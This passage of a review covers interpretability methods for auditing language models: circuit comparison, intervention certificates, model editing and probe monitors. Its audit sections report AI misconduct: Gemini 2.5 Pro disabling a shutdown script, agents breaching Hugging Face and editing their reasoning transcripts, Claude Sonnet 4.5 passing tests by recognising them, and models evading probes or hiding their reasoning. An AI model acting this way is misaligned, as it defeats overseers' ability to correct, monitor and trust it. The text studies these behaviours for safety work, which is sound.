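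where $L$ measures performance on input $x$ with right answer $y$, and $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model $M$ without that edge. Two versions of a task have similar circuits if their edges rank in a similar order.

Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight, and scored the edges of Gemma 2 2B on each. Linking subtasks whose edge scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five families, including sums where both numbers are the same length, sums where the first is longer and sums where the second is longer.

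Accuracy roughly followed the families, a pattern we would not expect if the model had learned the school method. The model got 70% of sums right when it added a two-digit number to a six-digit one, but 47% in the opposite order. It got 67% right with two six-digit numbers, 22% when the second had seven digits, and 48% when both had seven digits, although that last problem is harder to do by hand.

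However, the number of families depends on the threshold. At 0.4, all 64 subtasks form one family, and as the threshold approaches 1, each subtask becomes its own family.

Sun found a similar pattern with logical expressions in Microsoft's phi-1.5. Parentheses don't change the value of an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value, but the model used measurably different circuits with and without them, and adding them lowered its performance by 40%. When expressions also contained "and", parentheses could change the right answer, so the circuits should have differed. They did, and performance was more stable.

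These results link circuits to accuracy but don't show which causes the other. The scores measure changes in performance, so they might differ on some sums simply because the model gets those sums wrong. Sun did not swap the circuits and acknowledges that two of them may carry out the same algorithm, but argues that a model without such duplicates should still generalise better. The copying experiments give some reason to doubt this, because the larger Pythia models were at least 92.9% accurate even though their circuits varied.

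Sun also reports that circuits became more stable when two larger models wrote out their reasoning before judging statements about sports. The five groups of questions were random, so the comparison mostly measures how noisy the circuits are, not whether they stay the same across different kinds of question.

### Equal accuracy with different algorithms

High accuracy also doesn't show which algorithm a model uses. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hand-coded six algorithms as transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two count to find duplicates. Sun and Toneva then made 100 variants of each, and all 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so their answers alone would give little reason to suspect six different algorithms.

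Sun and Toneva can tell many of them apart without knowing the algorithms. For each of two models, they create a variant by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then check whether the model's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model, allowing for a linear transformation. After $n$ rounds with two such comparisons each, the score is

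$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

where $s$ is the number of times the model's own variant was at least as close. If it always is, $s = 2n$ and the congruity is 0. If it is closer only half the time, the activations cannot distinguish the two models, and the congruity is 1.

The average was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On indirect-object prompts, it was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier reports that the families use different circuits, but they also differ in their training data, so their activations could diverge for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

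The method also assumes that researchers have found the right circuit, since it treats everything outside it as irrelevant. Even the right circuit can fit more than one explanation. Sun and Toneva cite work by Méloux and colleagues (2025) in which one circuit fitted several algorithms and one algorithm fitted several circuits.

### What finite experiments can certify

If behaviour is not enough, researchers need interventions, and they can run only so many. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out which claims about a mechanism a limited number of interventions can establish. Their theory has three main terms:

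- A *claim* says that some property of the mechanism lies above or below a limit, such as "at most three heads are enough".
- A *certificate* is a rule for when to stop testing and assert the claim. If the claim is false, the rule asserts it with a probability of at most $\alpha$, for example 5%.
- The *information distance* $D^*$ is the average evidence that one intervention provides against the most similar mechanism for which the claim is false, given the best choice of interventions.

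A certificate that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

interventions. Suppose that copying a set of heads from another prompt changes the answer 95% of the time, and the claim is that it does so more than 90% of the time. Then $D^*$ is about 0.017, and a 5% error rate requires at least 180 interventions. If the true rate is 91%, $D^*$ falls to about 0.0006 and the minimum rises to about 5,200. The cost grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so claims close to their threshold are expensive.

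When $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data helps. He and colleagues construct two small networks, one with feedback connections and one without, that give identical outputs after a fixed delay. Experiments limited to those inputs and outputs can never tell them apart, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

For language models, the researchers measure circuit size by patching the outputs of a set of heads at the last token between two prompts with different answers. The circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set that switches the answer in more than a threshold share of cases, usually 90%. These sets are tiny because the rest of the model is left intact. By this measure, GPT-2 small needs only three heads to identify indirect objects, compared with the 26 in the circuit of Wang and colleagues, which also includes the heads that determine which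 name to copy.

Five models with the same architecture but different random starting weights needed two heads, although all six models were about 99% accurate or better. Part of this difference may come from the 90% threshold, because a set of heads that rises from 89.9% to 90.1% changes the circuit size even though the model hardly changes. With a 95% threshold, one model's circuit size went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training.

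He and colleagues then audited seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on indirect objects, capital cities and multiple-choice questions. Not every model did every task, so there were 16 combinations of model and task. For each, they searched for promising sets of heads and estimated each set's success rate in a pilot. They registered their claims and the predicted number of interventions before running the certificates on new prompts.

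They certified 220 of 223 claims that a given number of heads was enough, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. For 89% of these, the number of interventions fell within the range they had registered, which was meant to contain 80% of outcomes. Every certified set of heads also passed on a separate sample.

The opposite claim, that no smaller set is enough, takes far more interventions to test because every smaller set has to be ruled out. Testing all the individual heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and testing all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. All 118 such claims passed, and in six of the 16 combinations the two kinds of claim together gave the exact circuit size. The circuit for capital cities had two heads in the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

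Researchers often test many candidate circuits on one batch of prompts and report any that clears a threshold. This is much less reliable than using the certificates, because with many candidates, one is likely to do well by luck. He and colleagues tested the practice with a threshold half a percentage point above the best candidate's true rate, so none should have passed. It wrongly declared success 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificates made no such error in 3,600 audits.

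A certificate covers only the claim as stated, for prompts like those in the test. A certificate for prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store" does not extend to sentences with three names, where Rai and colleagues saw circuits fail. It shows that a set of heads can switch the answer, but not what algorithm produced the answer or whether other tasks need the same heads.

### Checks for a claim about shared or separate mechanisms

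Each of these checks would have caught a mistake that the experiments above revealed. The checks apply equally to circuits made of dictionary features, which can also distort or miss what the model uses.

| Check | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Find a circuit for each kind of prompt separately. | A circuit from mixed prompts was faithful to both addition and entity binding, which do not share a mechanism. |
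| Repeat the discovery on new prompts of the same kind. | Circuits for the same task and the same word frequencies differed between runs. |
| Swap the circuits in both directions. | Circuits for rare and common words had different edges but worked on each other's prompts. |
| Keep only the circuit's own edges in the test. | Keeping all of a component's connections inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. |
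| Try a second discovery method. | On the copying task, EAP-IG's circuits recovered little of the accuracy that ACDC's did at the same size. |
| Include a case with a known difference. | A test that is too weak to find separate mechanisms will always suggest a shared one. |
| Change the wording, the order and the answer words. | Heads that mattered for "yes" and "no" had half the effect for "cat" and "dog". |
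| Look inside the model even when behaviour matches. | Six different algorithms all reached at least 96% accuracy. |
| Fix the claim and its threshold first, then test on new prompts. | Picking the best of many circuits on 100 prompts confirmed a false claim 38% of the time. |

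## What can these methods establish in an audit?

An auditor checks claims about a model for people who did not build it. A claim about the model's internals is usually one of these four:

- A certain part of the model contributed to a particular output.
- A certain mechanism handles a kind of task.
- Changing that mechanism will leave other tasks alone.
- The model has no mechanism for a certain behaviour.

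Each needs different evidence, and machinery that serves many tasks causes different problems for each.

### Explaining one output

Researchers can show that a part contributed to an output by patching or ablating it on that prompt and measuring the change. This finding can be uninformative, though still true, when many tasks share the part, because an MLP block that helps with every task also helped with this one. Suppose an auditor wants to know why an AI agent deleted a customer's files. Ablating an early MLP block would change almost anything the agent does, so the auditor needs a similar prompt on which the agent leaves the files alone. Patching between the two prompts then shows which parts account for the difference in behavior.

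Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's investigations of AI incidents often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which features of the situation drove its decision.

Some of these questions can be answered without access to a model's internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems at a command line. The model was told that requesting the next problem would trigger its shutdown, but it could disable the shutdown script. It sometimes did, even when asked to allow the shutdown.

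The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and comply with the shutdown instruction. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. Changing the prompt is also a causal test, so this result is good evidence for their explanation.

Written reasoning is less reliable when a model can alter the record. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of their reasoning. METR found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out that it had missed better attempts.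 It also had no way to query the main model. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them.

A developer can investigate an incident later without having stored every activation, because running the same weights on the same text gives nearly the same activations. This requires the weights and an accurate transcript. If an agent has edited the transcript, the rerun produces activations that never occurred during the incident.

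### Explaining a kind of task

A claim about a kind of task needs evidence from many prompts, including new ones. Repeatedly finding the same parts is not enough. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the circuits for individual Boolean-logic questions shared most of their attention heads and MLP blocks, yet removing the shared parts did little more damage than removing random ones.

Shared components matter more when a model performs several tasks at once than when it produces a single output. An auditor might find a circuit that a model needs for medical advice and call it the medical-advice circuit, although the model also needs it to write a recipe. Testing the circuit on unrelated tasks guards against this mistake. If other tasks also use the circuit, the auditor can still say that medical advice depends on it, but cannot infer from its activity that the model is giving medical advice.

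The claim also applies to only one version of the model. Li and Subramani followed a small open model, OLMo-2-1B, through its training and found that circuits for individual examples overlapped most within the first 32 billion tokens and less after that. An auditor who studied an early checkpoint could therefore overestimate how much the finished model's circuits overlap. Further training would be a reason to repeat the audit.

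### Editing as a test of separation

If a mechanism serves only one task, developers should be able to change it without affecting anything else. Model editing tests this by changing a few weights to alter a model's output about a fact.

Suppose an editor wants a model to place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentions the Louvre, a vector $k$ reaches a weight matrix $W$ in an MLP block, and the matrix returns $Wk$. The editor has worked out that the output $v^*$ would lead to "Rome" instead. The smallest change to the matrix that produces this output is

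$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k \cdot k}$$

For any other input $x$, the output then changes by

$$(W' - W)\,x = (v^* - Wk)\,\frac{k \cdot x}{k \cdot k}$$

An input perpendicular to $k$ is unaffected. But if $x$ has the same length as $k$ and a cosine similarity of 0.1 to it, its output moves by a tenth of the change intended for the Louvre. Feature superposition makes small overlaps like this common.

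One such error may be harmless, but errors can accumulate. If an editor made 1,000 edits and each moved the output for $x$ by a tenth of a full edit in an unrelated direction, the combined shift would be about $0.1 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 3.2$ full edits. Later layers could amplify or suppress this shift, so the edited model would still need to be tested.

Edits can also change too little. Elhelo and colleagues found in 2026 that models retrieve the same fact partly through different heads and neurons, depending on the kind of question. An edit that works for "Where is the Louvre?" might therefore leave the old answer intact in a multiple-choice test. Their experiments removed parts of the models rather than rewriting facts, so this prediction about editing still needs a direct test.

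Li and Subramani likewise expect that editing a matrix used by many tasks may affect other behaviours. They cite Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023), who found that editing techniques can have low specificity, and Hase and colleagues (2023), who found that knowing where a model stores a fact does not straightforwardly help researchers edit it. These findings are too old to show how large the side effects are in current models, but the reasons for expecting side effects remain.

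Locating a fact doesn't help much with editing it. Patching identifies the places that carry the fact when the model answers normally, but these can differ from the places where a change will alter the answer. For example, an edit in a late layer can override the city that an earlier layer retrieved, even if the late layer originally had nothing to do with the Louvre.

The same distinction applies to features from a sparse autoencoder. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. Someone choosing a feature to change should therefore look at what it affects as well as which texts activate it.

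Li and Subramani point out that their results apply less directly to interventions on directions in the activations, which leave the rest of each component unchanged. This is a reason to prefer such interventions for changing one behaviour, but they may still affect other tasks, since several tasks can use the same direction.

Whatever the method, showing that a change is clean requires testing tasks the editor did not intend to affect. The tests should include closely related questions, such as those about other museums in Paris, because these are the most likely to produce vectors similar to $k$. They should also include unrelated skills and several ways of asking about the edited fact.

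### Showing that a mechanism is absent

The hardest claims to support are claims of absence, such as the claim that a model has no mechanism for sabotaging its developers' work, and these may be the ones developers and the public care about most. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so its researchers must rely on more limited tests and observations.

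Limited tests can at least put a bound on how often a behaviour occurs. If it occurs independently in a share $p$ of cases, the probability of seeing it in none of $n$ tests is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With 3,000 tests and a failure rate of $p = 0.001$, the chance of seeing no failures is about 5%. So 3,000 tests without a failure are good evidence that the rate is below 0.1%. A system that handles a million requests a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model treats them like real requests.

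Anthropic found a case where this assumption failed. As Nanda and colleagues recount, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly fell to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers identified a direction $v$ in the activations that represented being in a test, and subtracted it:

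$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The rate rose to about 8% when the researchers suppressed the direction. They weakened one cause of misleading behavioural tests and reran the tests, without having to find a circuit for misbehaviour. Like an ablation, this kind of experiment needs a control, in this case random vectors of the same length.

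Anthropic used a similar approach in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the researchers trained a linear probe to detect the concept of being tested. In experiments that tempted the model to cheat, the probe indicated awareness of the test 8–17% of the time. The researchers then suppressed the concept to see how the model's behaviour changed.

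These percentages are only as reliable as the probe. Astral Codex Ten explains that a probe reflects the contexts researchers used to build it, and that a model may represent one idea along several directions. If Mythos Preview represented some tests differently, the probe would miss those representations and the intervention would leave them in place. The probe might also respond to puzzles or artificial wording that only resemble a test.

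Awareness of a test does not always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about the evaluation itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The difference seems to depend partly on what a model takes the evaluation to be testing.

When tasks share components, it is especially difficult to show that a model lacks a harmful ability by searching its parts. To deceive someone, a model might need to track what the person knows, plan ahead and write persuasively. Each of these abilities has innocent uses, so the harm may come only from combining them, as in Nanda's example of the neurons for pointed objects and socks.

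A failed search for a hidden goal is more informative if researchers know how often their methods succeed. Nanda and colleagues describe an exercise in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to discover it. Repeating the exercise with many goals would give a detection rate. If auditors found 18 of 20 planted goals, failing to find one in a new model would be meaningful evidence that it had none. But a goal that emerged during ordinary training might be harder to find than a planted one.

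Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, will investigate narrower claims in an assessment that OpenAI agreed to in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that Apollo will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert safeguards, whether demanding tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it inside OpenAI, and whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Evidence could support all four claims without showing that the models are incapable of subversion.

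### Probes and circuits in practice

For monitoring, laboratories can use much simpler tools than circuits. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the usual baseline, a logistic regression that researchers train on labelled activations from one layer:

$$P(\text{concept} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

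Training sets the direction $w$ and the constant $b$. Scoring an activation then requires one dot product, which takes almost no computation compared with the forward pass. Tillman and Mossing also study two ways to improve on this baseline by using more computation. They either prompt the model with a description of what to look for before applying the probe, or train a sparse autoencoder first.

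| | Linear probe | Circuit analysis |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers need | labelled examples of a concept | a behaviour and suitable comparison prompts |
| Cost for each new input | one dot product per activation | many extra runs, or a search using gradients |
| What a good result shows | the activations contain information related to the concept | certain parts affect the answer |
| How it can mislead | the probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept | the circuit may be general machinery or leave out backup parts |

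A probe is useful for checking every request and flagging the few that deserve a closer look. It doesn't establish any of the four audit claims by itself, because a model can represent a concept without using it.

When harmful requests are rare, a probe's alarms need a closer look. Suppose a service handles a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A probe that flags 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the others gives 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Only about one alarm in a hundred is correct, so blocking every flagged request would be a poor policy. But a slower, more accurate system would have to check only about 10,000 requests instead of a million.

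*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a summary of recent research, describes safeguards of this kind developed by Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both use a probe first and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's version uses all the layers and checks both the request and the answer for misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It did well when testers tried to defeat it. Google DeepMind's version uses one middle layer and checks only the request, for help with cyberattacks, which is a harder category. Existing jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tried.

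Both systems are meant to catch people misusing a model. Detecting a model that is itself pursuing a harmful goal raises another difficulty, which the two papers did not address. If developers penalise a model during training whenever a probe detects a concept, the model may keep using the concept but represent it in a way the probe no longer detects. Using some probes only for checks, not for training, would reduce this risk.

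Circuit analysis remains useful when researchers need to know why a probe has responded. But more complicated methods are worth using only when they improve results enough to justify the extra work. Nanda and colleagues report that, in the work on Sonnet 4.5, sparse autoencoders did not beat simple steering at suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. They advise spending a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything more complicated.

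### Why laboratories want more internal evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers can monitor this text, which remains valuable. Henry quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its reasoning monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

A monitor that reads only a model's text depends on the relevant reasoning appearing there. As models become able to do more work within their forward passes, they can leave more steps out of the text. Training can also change what a model writes without changing what it does. In either case, the monitor has less evidence. The activations still contain every intermediate result that affects the output, although researchers may not know how to read it.

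There are signs that this is already happening. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

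Lindsey gives this as one reason for a change in priorities he announced on 3 December 2026. His team at Anthropic used to focus on a long-term effort to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

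Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change of direction a year earlier. Nanda and colleagues wrote that a nearly complete explanation of a model still seemed far off. They now choose a practical goal and measure progress with a task that has a clear outcome, such as finding a model's hidden goal. They concede that undirected research might produce larger breakthroughs, and team members disagree about how much of it to do.

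Some outside experts will also examine model internals. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi reports that Goodfire's interpretability researchers will work inside OpenAI, analysing model internals mainly to monitor and debug training runs. The four groups can receive model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what their work requires. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

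### What the law requires

OpenAI entered these agreements voluntarily, but the EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing systemic risk. Article 55, as adopted in 2024, requires them to evaluate their models using state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to conduct adversarial testing. The article does not mention activations, circuits or interpretability, so it does not expressly require anyone to examine a model's internals.

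Article 92 allows the European Commission to request access to a model, including its source code, to conduct its own evaluation. This lets regulators inspect models without requiring routine inspections. If monitoring activations becomes standard practice, regulators could argue that an evaluation without it no longer reflects the state of the art.
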